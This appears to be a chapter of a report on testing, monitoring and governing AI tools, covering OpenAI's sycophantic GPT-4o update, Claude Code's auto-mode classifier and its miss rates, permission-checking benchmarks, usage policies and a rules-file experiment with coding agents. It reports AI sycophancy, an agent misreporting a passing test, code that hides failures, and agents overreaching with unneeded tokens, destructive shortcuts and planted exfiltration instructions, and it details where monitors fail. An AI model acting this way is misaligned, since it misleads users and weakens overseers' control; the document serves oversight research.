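In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well in the company's tests. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April and made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

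Before release, OpenAI scored the model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. It also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

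Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The training explains part of the failure. OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like agreeable replies. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The A/B test relied on much the same kind of approval, so it was badly suited to detecting sycophancy.

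OpenAI then announced several changes to its release rules:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Expert testers' hands-on checks count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
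- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the update won the A/B test partly because its users were more likely to return each day. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy before release. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the late-March version the company restored was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

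By August 2025 OpenAI had a test for sycophancy and used it on GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052. In early A/B traffic, sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two measures differ and both are OpenAI's own, but once the company tested for sycophancy, its results roughly matched what happened in use. In October it added a test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. In May, emotional reliance had been a research topic that played no part in release decisions.

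### Test results and results in use

Few studies follow a tool from its tests into use. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026) reviewed 43 publications, of which 31 were descriptive or benchmark studies and only two were randomised trials. Most of the publications assessed a model's answers or fictional cases instead of real care.

Williams and colleagues compared a new model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, later, in real conversations with the new model.

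This method was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the company's usual tests. It was weaker at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

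The method's worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up differed from the real product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This strongly supports testing the whole product, though the evidence comes from a company studying its own models. The researchers also improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, before looking at the outcomes, so these were not purely advance forecasts.

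A hospital study found a clearer drop in performance. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that searches cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, the tool had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. An F1 score combines the share of real cases that a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then ran the tool on live data for three months, covering 884 new notes, without showing staff its output. It scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

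Those figures are not strictly comparable, because the later scores also cover the tool's judgements about severity, cause and certainty. However, the score for one of those judgements, whether the clinician blamed the immunotherapy, fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 or higher to 0.77. The researchers suggest that the new notes used different templates and described a wider range of cases than the old ones. They had also refined the tool's instructions on just 26 notes, all from patients with the same side effect.

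The tool could still be useful with those scores. In a randomised trial, 17 research staff labelled 20 notes, some with the tool's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Test scores should therefore also be compared with what people achieve unaided.

A tool can perform as well in silent running as it did in earlier tests. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports six months of silent running at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a program predicted whether a child's stay would be short or long. It was right 78% of the time, consistent with its earlier tests. The program was not a language model, and its task was much narrower than reading free-text notes.

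### How long to test before release

The argument for long validation is that patients should not discover errors that testers could have found. A release is also hard to reverse once staff depend on the tool. Better testing could have caught most of the failures in this section. For example, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

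However, no realistic amount of testing will find very rare failures. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the clinic would need 300,000 tests without a failure. At two minutes a draft, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one clinician's work. Williams and colleagues likewise note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. During testing, staff also go without a tool that might prevent errors of their own. In the Kenyan study, 8% of records contained a risk in the clinician's first notes that was gone after the clinician had used the tool.

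Staged release is the usual compromise. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends silent running, then a small pilot, then a study that compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool. It also recommends suspending the tool if its performance falls outside limits the developers set in advance. Silent running is especially worthwhile because the messages are real and no patient can receive a bad reply. At 200 drafts a day, the clinic would collect 3,000 in 15 days, though someone would still have to read them. Silent running can't show how clinicians respond to the drafts, so a pilot has to follow.

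Staged release should follow the hazard tests, not replace them. A missed-dose error that could kill someone may not turn up during a two-week pilot, but a tester can check for it in an afternoon. Each stage needs its own pass criteria and someone looking for harm, and the clinic has to keep sampling the tool's outputs after full release. OpenAI's A/B test was one such stage, and the sycophantic update passed it because the company was measuring what users liked. The clinic should also test the version it would return to in an emergency, since OpenAI's rollback restored a model with the same fault.

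## Checking outputs automatically

An automated output check can stop a particular bad draft while a tool is in use. Testing before release can't do this, though it shows roughly how often the tool goes wrong. Which errors a check catches depends on its method and the information it receives.

### Kinds of check

The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of check | An error it can catch | An error it can't catch |
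|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and format checks | A draft has no patient name | The name is right but the advice is wrong |
| Tests of code | A function returns the wrong total for a sample invoice | The function fails on a kind of invoice that no test includes |
| Static analysis of code | A program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command | A program safely calculates the wrong discount |
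| Comparison with source documents | A draft says 10 mg where the record says 5 mg | The record itself is out of date |
| Trained classifier | A patient describes a heart attack in words that no keyword list contains | A calm, well-written reply is about to go to the wrong patient |
| Second language model as judge | A reply answers a different question from the one the patient asked | Both models have learned the same outdated guidance |

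Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and a developer can read them to see exactly what they block. However, they work only for conditions that somebody can write as a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the permission rules built into the product. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect the content the assistant saves. An automated analysis estimated that the built-in rules could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, and labels from two human annotators suggested that the true share was lower.

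Tests run the code on chosen inputs, while static analysis examines the code without running it. Tests are less reliable when the coding assistant that wrote the program also writes them, because the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a case in which a coding agent said that its one test passed, although its work failed all three of the study's hidden tests. Somebody other than the agent should therefore write some of the tests and keep them where the agent can't read or change them.

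The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, so some checks first run the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and compare the files before and after. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. In another case, a database update also deleted three tables. The sandbox exposed both side effects, and a typical decision took about three seconds. A sandbox can't show effects that depend on the live system, such as a second copy of an email reaching real customers.

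Software compares a draft with its sources by extracting particular facts, such as a medicine and its dose, and looking them up in the record. This works best for facts that the record stores in separate fields. It checks only what the draft contains, so to catch omissions, developers have to list what each kind of draft must include.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful. It gives each new output a score, and the developers choose the threshold at which it flags an output. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more acceptable ones.

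A language model acting as a judge takes its instructions in ordinary language, so developers can change its task without collecting new examples. But its accuracy can differ greatly between types of error. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a security scanner driven by a language model and tests it on a standard set of Python programs. With Claude Sonnet-5 as the model, the scanner caught every case of SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command, and raised no false alarms. It caught only half the cases of code injection, in which the attacker's text runs as part of the program.

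With an older model, MiniMax-2.5, the same scanner caught only 60% of the SQL injections. An average over all types of flaw would hide such gaps. A new judge model also needs its own tests, even if the rest of the check is unchanged.

### What happens after a flag

The developers must also decide whether the software should block an output that fails, repair it, have the tool try again, or hand the case to a person.

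Blocking is the safest choice for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. At the clinic, blocking a draft would leave a patient without an answer, so the clinic needs another way to reply when a draft is blocked.

Automatic repair suits small errors with only one possible correction, such as a date in the wrong format. It is dangerous when the software has to guess. For example, a draft might list a dose of 10 mg while the record still lists 5 mg because a doctor has just raised the dose. Software that changed the draft to 5 mg would introduce an error, and the clinician reading it would see no sign that the draft and the record had differed.

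A retry works better if the tool receives the reason for the block. In both cases from *Shall We Approve?*, the agent used the reason to find a safe way to finish the task. After the deployment tool failed the check, for example, the agent copied the files itself. Retries need a limit, though, because each attempt gives the check another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous drafts and the tool keeps writing dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

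A handoff to a person is best when the decision needs information or authority the software doesn't have. It protects people only if someone responds in time, which didn't happen for the patient with the tight chest.

A check can also crash or return an answer that the other software can't read. For dangerous actions, the developers should treat this as a block, but record it separately from a real refusal, because otherwise they could mistake a broken check for a strict one.

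### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Claude Code can run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before each action, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automated check that takes over most of these approvals. The check mainly targets overreach, where the assistant is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, a user asks the assistant to "clean up old branches", and it also tries to delete the copies on a shared server.

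Most actions never reach the check. Claude Code automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has already approved with a narrow rule. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since programmers can review and reverse them with version control. The check covers the rest, including shell commands, web requests, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

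The check, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a language model with written instructions. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the assistant's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may include an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks useful facts. For example, if the assistant proposes canceling a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the assistant looked the job up or invented it.

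Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and file contents made the classifier worse at catching overreach. It missed the least overreach when given only the proposed actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, it re-examines the same information in the second stage, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.

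This order makes sense because no later stage can correct the error if the first stage wrongly allows an action. If it wrongly flags one, the second stage can still lift the block after a short delay. The cautious first stage also saves money, because the slower reasoning runs only on the small share of actions it flags.

Anthropic's own tests gave these results:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real actions | Misses in 52 real overreaching actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
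|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% (850) | 6.6% | 1.8% (18) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (40) | 17% (about 9) | 5.7% (57) |

The second stage can only lift blocks, so it was bound to reduce false alarms and could not reduce misses. Its usefulness depends on how well it tells good actions from bad ones, and it lifted about 95% of the mistaken blocks and roughly one in nine of the correct ones.

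Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would miss about one of them and raise almost 850 false alarms, so only one block in 46 would be correct. Both stages together would miss three or four and raise 40 false alarms, so about three blocks in ten would be correct. The second stage avoids about 390 false alarms for each extra miss. Programmers would probably accept that if a miss meant losing an hour's work, but perhaps not if it could destroy a company's customer records.

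When the check blocks an action, Claude Code tells the assistant why and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. The retries matter because even a false alarm rate of 0.4% would give a session of 200 acceptable actions about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

### How far to trust the 17%

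Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise miss rate. Nine misses in 52 is 17.3%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This comes to 0.196 ± 0.102, so the check may miss roughly 9% to 30% of overreaching actions. The first stage's 6.6% is even less certain. It corresponds to 3.4 misses out of 52, so it can't be a simple count and may be an average over several runs.

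The interval accounts only for chance, and the 52 cases have other weaknesses. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage, so the result may be too favourable.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to fix the problem, but each change's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

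*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, focused on this weakness, using 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the task was not. The assistant took 253 actions that changed something, and the check missed 81% of the dangerous ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

The rate is much higher partly because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous and partly because it counts everything the assistant did, including the 37% of actions that were of kinds that never reach the classifier. Those unchecked actions explain only part of the gap. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues regard their result as measuring different work, not as contradicting the 17%. Another company could not predict its own rate from either figure,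 since that rate depends on how clearly its staff write their requests.

Anthropic has since changed the check and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them.

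Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks before and after some of these changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that 7% is not the rate in real use. Anthropic also reports that the check caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

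### Whether checks respect permission

Permission is hard to check automatically because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who agreed to it. An employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 50 such scenarios. Each has four versions with the same action, two with valid permission and two without, so a check that always allows the action, or always blocks it, gets half the versions wrong.

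They tested eight checks on 160 of these versions, half of them lawful and half forbidden. Two checks got every answer right. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content classifier included for comparison, allowed all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is unsurprising because an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive, so developers should not expect a content filter to enforce permissions.

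Another result shows why a count of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety. The researchers asked a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its decision along with the relevant policy requirements and evidence. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden requests went through, but the model correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped only because the software could not read the model's answers. The same problem affected lawful requests, and only 10 of 80 went ahead.

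Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format made every answer readable and raised the number of completed lawful requests to 71, and still no forbidden requests got through. But the model's judgement remained unreliable. In three more runs with some randomness in its answers, it let through six, zero and three forbidden requests. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, let none through in the same format but refused five or six lawful requests each time.

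Adding a second reviewer can prevent many wrong approvals, or it can mostly block lawful requests. Jing and colleagues also used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, 767 of them lawful, and required every reviewer to agree before a request could proceed. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one forbidden request. Adding a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, stopped that request but also vetoed 171 lawful ones. When Qwen3.5-27B instead reviewed the approvals of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, it removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and vetoed only eight lawful requests.

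The rule for combining reviewers determines which kind of error becomes less common. If any reviewer can veto an action, extra reviewers reduce misses but add false alarms. In Claude Code, both stages have to agree on a block, so the second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. A second reviewer also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change that makes the check block one of them. The clinic's set might include a request from a daughter who has her father's written permission to ask about his medicines. Testing the same request after he has withdrawn permission, when it should be blocked, would show whether the check depends on permission or allows all daughters.

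The study has important limits. The researchers drafted the 50 scenarios with AI assistance, and all three people who labelled them work in security, so a doctor or lawyer might read some of the policies differently. The models may have encountered the public examples during training. Each case also involves only one decision, while in a long session the evidence of permission may be scattered over hours of messages.

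### Code that hides its own failures

Checks on code have a particular difficulty with programs that report success when they have failed. This invented function sends a reply to a patient:

```python
def send_reply(reply):
    try:
        mail_server.send(reply)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "sent"
```

Suppose a function that emails clinicians' answers to patients ignores errors and returns "sent" even when the mail server is down. The clinician believes the patient has an answer, while the patient keeps waiting. A test with a working mail server passes, so finding the fault requires someone to write a test in which the server fails and the function must report it. Static analysis can warn about code that ignores every error, but many scanners look mainly for security flaws and known bugs, and may miss this function because its code is valid.

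Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that coding assistants produce this kind of fault more often than people do. He attributes this to developers training the models partly on human ratings, in which raters penalize a crash more than a poor result. The models may therefore learn to write code that keeps running even when its results are poor.

To test for the pattern, he built a scanner with 15 checks for concealed failure, 13 of them automated. He ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. The clearest difference was in code that suppresses errors, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. Several other checks showed almost no difference, and one found more problems in the human files.

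This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but weak evidence for its cause. The AI-attributed files may do different jobs from the human ones, even when they match in size and language. Parris designed the scanner around his own hypothesis, and its severity ratings follow fixed rules that can't account for whether ignoring an error was deliberate and harmless. He acknowledges that only a controlled comparison of models with and without training on human feedback could test the explanation directly.

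In a separate comparison, Parris had a language model judge three files from the AI-assisted business system that prompted the project. The scanner had recorded 22 failed checks in them, and the model passed 17. Parris suspects that the judge has the same bias towards apparent success as the models that write the code. However, nobody established which of the scanner's findings were real faults, so some of the disagreement may be due to scanner errors. Even so, a team that relies on a model to review code written by a model should plant a few hidden failures and count how many the judge finds.

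### Assuring the check instead of the model

Testing a language model thoroughly is hard because it can produce almost any text and its supplier may change it every few months. Developers can instead base the safety argument on a simple, well-tested check that every draft must pass before it reaches the patient. They need to show that the check stops dangerous drafts, but they may not have to prove that the model never writes one.

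For example, the clinic could allow only drafts whose medicine, strength and number of tablets all match the current prescription, and hand off everything else. The clinic's list has a finite number of medicines and doses, so the developers could test the comparison on every one. Those test results still hold for the comparison when the supplier updates the model, but the developers must confirm that the software still extracts the doses correctly from the new model's drafts.

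The approach works only if every draft passes through the check, the check receives the facts that separate safe drafts from dangerous ones, and there is a safe alternative when the check rejects a draft. The clinic has that alternative only if a clinician is available to answer. An aircraft or a ventilator can't safely stop and wait for someone.

The main limit of automatic checking is that many dangers have no simple definition. Software can compare two doses exactly, but no fixed rule can determine whether a reassuring sentence will persuade a sick patient to stay at home. A language model might be able to judge this, but developers would then have to verify a second model with the same kinds of weakness as the first.

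The quality of the original model still matters. If the check misses 5% of dangerous drafts, it will let through an average of one a month from a model that writes 20 and ten a month from a model that writes 200. The worse model would also trigger 190 correct handoffs a month instead of 19, and the clinic might not have enough clinicians to answer them.

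## Setting rules for how the tool may be used

The clinic can avoid some dangerous drafts by not using the tool for certain messages. For example, its usage policy requires staff to write all replies about new symptoms themselves. This rule doesn't require software that understands medicine, but it works only if staff know and follow it.

### Three kinds of rule

Two organisations write usage policies for the clinic's assistant. The company that provides the language model sets conditions for all its customers, and the clinic sets rules for its own staff. The developers also write instructions for the model, such as "never suggest a change of dose", and add them to its input along with each patient's message. These instructions may read like a policy, but they work differently:

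| | Provider's usage policy | Employer's policy | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Customers and often their users, by contract | Staff, through their employment | Nobody, because the text only influences the output |
| Who can notice a breach | The provider, from requests and outputs | Managers, colleagues and auditors | Testers, reviewing users and automated checks |
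| What follows | A warning, limits on use or loss of access | Retraining, discipline or withdrawal of the tool | Nothing, unless a check or a person stops the output |

The provider can examine requests and outputs, but it can't tell whether a clinician opened the patient's record before approving a reply. The clinic can check that in its own logs, though it can't see what a receptionist types into a chatbot on her own phone.

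Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the customers of a business that builds on its model, Claude. Anthropic may warn people who break the policy, or limit or end their access. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm commentary, points out that a business could therefore be penalised for what its users do. If Anthropic closed a clinic's account because one receptionist misused the assistant, every clinician there would lose access to it.

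When a model writes something its instructions forbid, its developers can reword the instructions or add software that blocks the output, but they cannot discipline the model. They remain responsible for both the instructions and the software.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, forbid customers from offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, law, employment, housing and credit. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement" or say what qualifications the reviewer of a high-stakes action needs.

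Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, is more specific. A qualified person "must meaningfully review" AI-generated advice in a high-risk area, and have the authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The same rule applies before anyone uses an AI recommendation to make a decision about a person, such as rejecting a job application.

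The two companies differ most on disclosure. Anthropic's policy requires that a person who receives high-risk advice be "clearly told that AI was used to produce it". OpenAI has no such general requirement, although it bans deceit and forbids customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

Anthropic counts advice about a dose as high-risk. If the clinic's assistant ran on Claude, a clinician would have to review the reply about the blood pressure tablets, and the clinic would have to tell the patient that AI had helped write it. With an OpenAI model, the clinician's approval would probably count as appropriate involvement, and OpenAI's policy would not require the clinic to mention AI. Confirming an appointment is not high-risk under Anthropic's definitions, but deciding who gets the earliest one could be, because the definitions include setting a patient's priority on a waiting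 list.

Anthropic exempts internal drafts and summaries from human review, provided they are not the advice the person finally receives. A summary of a patient's history for her doctor clearly qualifies, but a draft reply that the doctor approves unchanged is much harder to call internal, since the patient receives the same words. Anthropic also waives review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but it still requires review of a reduced payment.

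Both companies have recently changed who has to comply. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, OpenAI's earlier wording banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. The new wording concerns people who build or offer tools for others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which explained the previous version, limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, but the current version has no such limit. The clinic therefore needs someone to read each update and to check the law, because some jurisdictions have their own requirements for human oversight.

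### Turning "review carefully" into a testable rule

Providers write rules for every kind of customer, so phrases like "meaningfully review" are bound to be vague. The clinic can be precise because it knows its own staff and software. If it writes only "review drafts carefully" in its policy, managers can't tell whether staff are complying, and after any error managers can claim that the review wasn't careful enough.

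A testable rule specifies the permitted uses, the reviewer, the evidence of review and the conditions for stopping. Software should enforce as much of it as possible. The clinic's rule might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Staff may use the assistant for replies to adult patients about appointments, repeat prescriptions and medicines they already take. Staff write all other replies themselves. | Each month, sort 100 AI-drafted replies by topic and count those outside the list |
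| Reviewer | The duty clinician on the day's rota approves every reply. | Compare the names on the approvals with the rota |
| Evidence | If a reply mentions a dose, the clinician opens the current prescription and selects the entry that supports the dose. The software saves the selection. | Compare the dose with the saved entry for every reply in the monthly sample |
| Disclosure | Each reply names the clinician who reviewed it and states that AI helped to draft it. | Search the sent replies for the statement |
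| Stop condition | If a wrong dose reaches a patient, the practice manager switches off drafts about medicines that day. Only the medical director may switch them back on. | Run a drill with a made-up error report and time the response |
| Technical limit | The "send" button works only for the duty clinician, and only after she has selected any entry the rule requires. | Try to send a reply from a receptionist's account, then one without a selected entry |

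This rule would probably have caught the doubled dose. The dose in the draft reply is two tablets, but the prescription is for one a day, so a clinician looking for an entry that supports two would find none. She would reject the draft and write the reply herself. If the rule had been "review carefully", she might have approved the draft from memory.

If 100 of the day's 200 drafts mention a dose and each selection takes 20 seconds, the rule adds 33 minutes a day to clinicians' work. Unless management adds that time to the rota, some will click the first entry on the list. The saved entry also proves only that the clinician selected it. It doesn't show whether she compared it with the draft or how well reviewers detect errors.

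Courts have begun to write such rules for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an amendment to US court rules under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Whether a case exists is easier to check than how careful a lawyer was, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. A rule that only named an approved research tool would be weaker, because legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study that the library cites.

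### Whether people follow the rules

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which University of Melbourne researchers conducted with the accounting firm KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting sensitive company information into public tools. These answers are self-reported, and some employees may have hidden breaches or unknowingly broken rules they had never read. The survey also can't show how often the breaches caused harm.

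Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and read 190 Reddit posts and comments. By then Google, Apple and Samsung had banned internal use of AI assistants over concerns about security, quality and privacy. The interviewees also distrusted the assistants' suggestions, but they widely used the assistants for security-critical work such as generating code and looking for vulnerabilities. They said they checked the suggestions much as they would check code written by a person.

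The interviews can't show how many people obey a ban, because the researchers accepted only people who already used AI assistants. Most interviewees were also freelancers or self-employed, so many probably had no employer to write a policy.

Court decisions provide a record of breaches that doesn't rely on self-reporting. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before AI, yet some file documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about these invented cases, beginning with decisions like *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. According to Vaquill (2026), a blog from a company that sells legal software, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

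The list has tripled in length in less than a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an estimate of 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gives 1,545 on 4 June. These counts imply about five new entries a day from January to early June, and the pace has been about the same since then.

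Charlotin asks readers of *AI Hallucination Cases* to send him decisions he has missed, so the count depends partly on how many people know about the list. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* repeats his warning, made when he had found 121 cases, that the list doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, analysed the American cases and found that its own data went out of date almost immediately.

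The list can't give a rate of non-compliance because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. It omits false citations that judges missed or didn't mention in a decision, and it includes people who represented themselves and had no law firm's policy to follow. It does show that false citations have continued despite a clear professional duty and the public embarrassment, and sometimes fines, that follow a breach.

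### An experiment with written rules for coding agents

Programmers often put a rules file in a project folder, and a coding agent's software adds the text to the model's input. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, published on 19 November 2026, tests whether such a file controls what an agent does. Its author, Sandeep Dhuri, gave small programming projects to four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. He switched off their permission prompts to study the file separately.

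Each project had one of three set-ups: no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Some projects also contained one of four temptations:

- a forbidden route around a service that had refused a request
- a destructive shortcut, next to a powerful access token the task didn't need
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address
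- a recommendation to install an invented software package

For these projects, the rules file included an extra rule against the temptation in question. Three agents each tried five projects per temptation under each set-up, which gave 15 runs for each combination and 180 in all. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a simple filter that blocks listed requests before they reach the service. There was no gate for the package. The results for the three gated temptations were:

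| File | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | Off | 45 | 7 | 7 |

With the gate in place, OpenCode made all 11 forbidden requests, across five runs, and the gate blocked every one. Without the gate, the service itself refused the requests in three of the seven runs.

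The study's formal measure of a crossing was narrower. It excluded those three runs and another in which the agent contacted the planted address without sending its token, but it counted installing the invented package. By this measure, agents crossed a boundary in four of 60 runs with the neutral file. No agent installed the package in the 30 runs with the rules file or no file.

The analysis plan Dhuri published before the experiment required at least 20 runs per set-up for a verdict on each temptation. Four agents with five projects each would have given 20, but his prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out before it could attempt these projects, which left 15 runs.

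A mistake in his script was a bigger problem. He had meant to run the no-file and rules-file set-ups with and without the gate, but ran them only with it. A gate that blocks every forbidden request reduces crossings to zero whatever the file contains, so even 1,000 such runs could not have shown whether the file prevents crossings. The ungated runs can't show this either, because they used the neutral file.

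The rules file may have made some difference. Without it, OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs with the destructive shortcut. With the file, which forbade using credentials not given for the task, the token never reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt to use it. Five runs are too few to show whether the file caused the difference. But agents asked a person before the destructive action less often with the file (eight of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15), which is the opposite of what the file's author would want.

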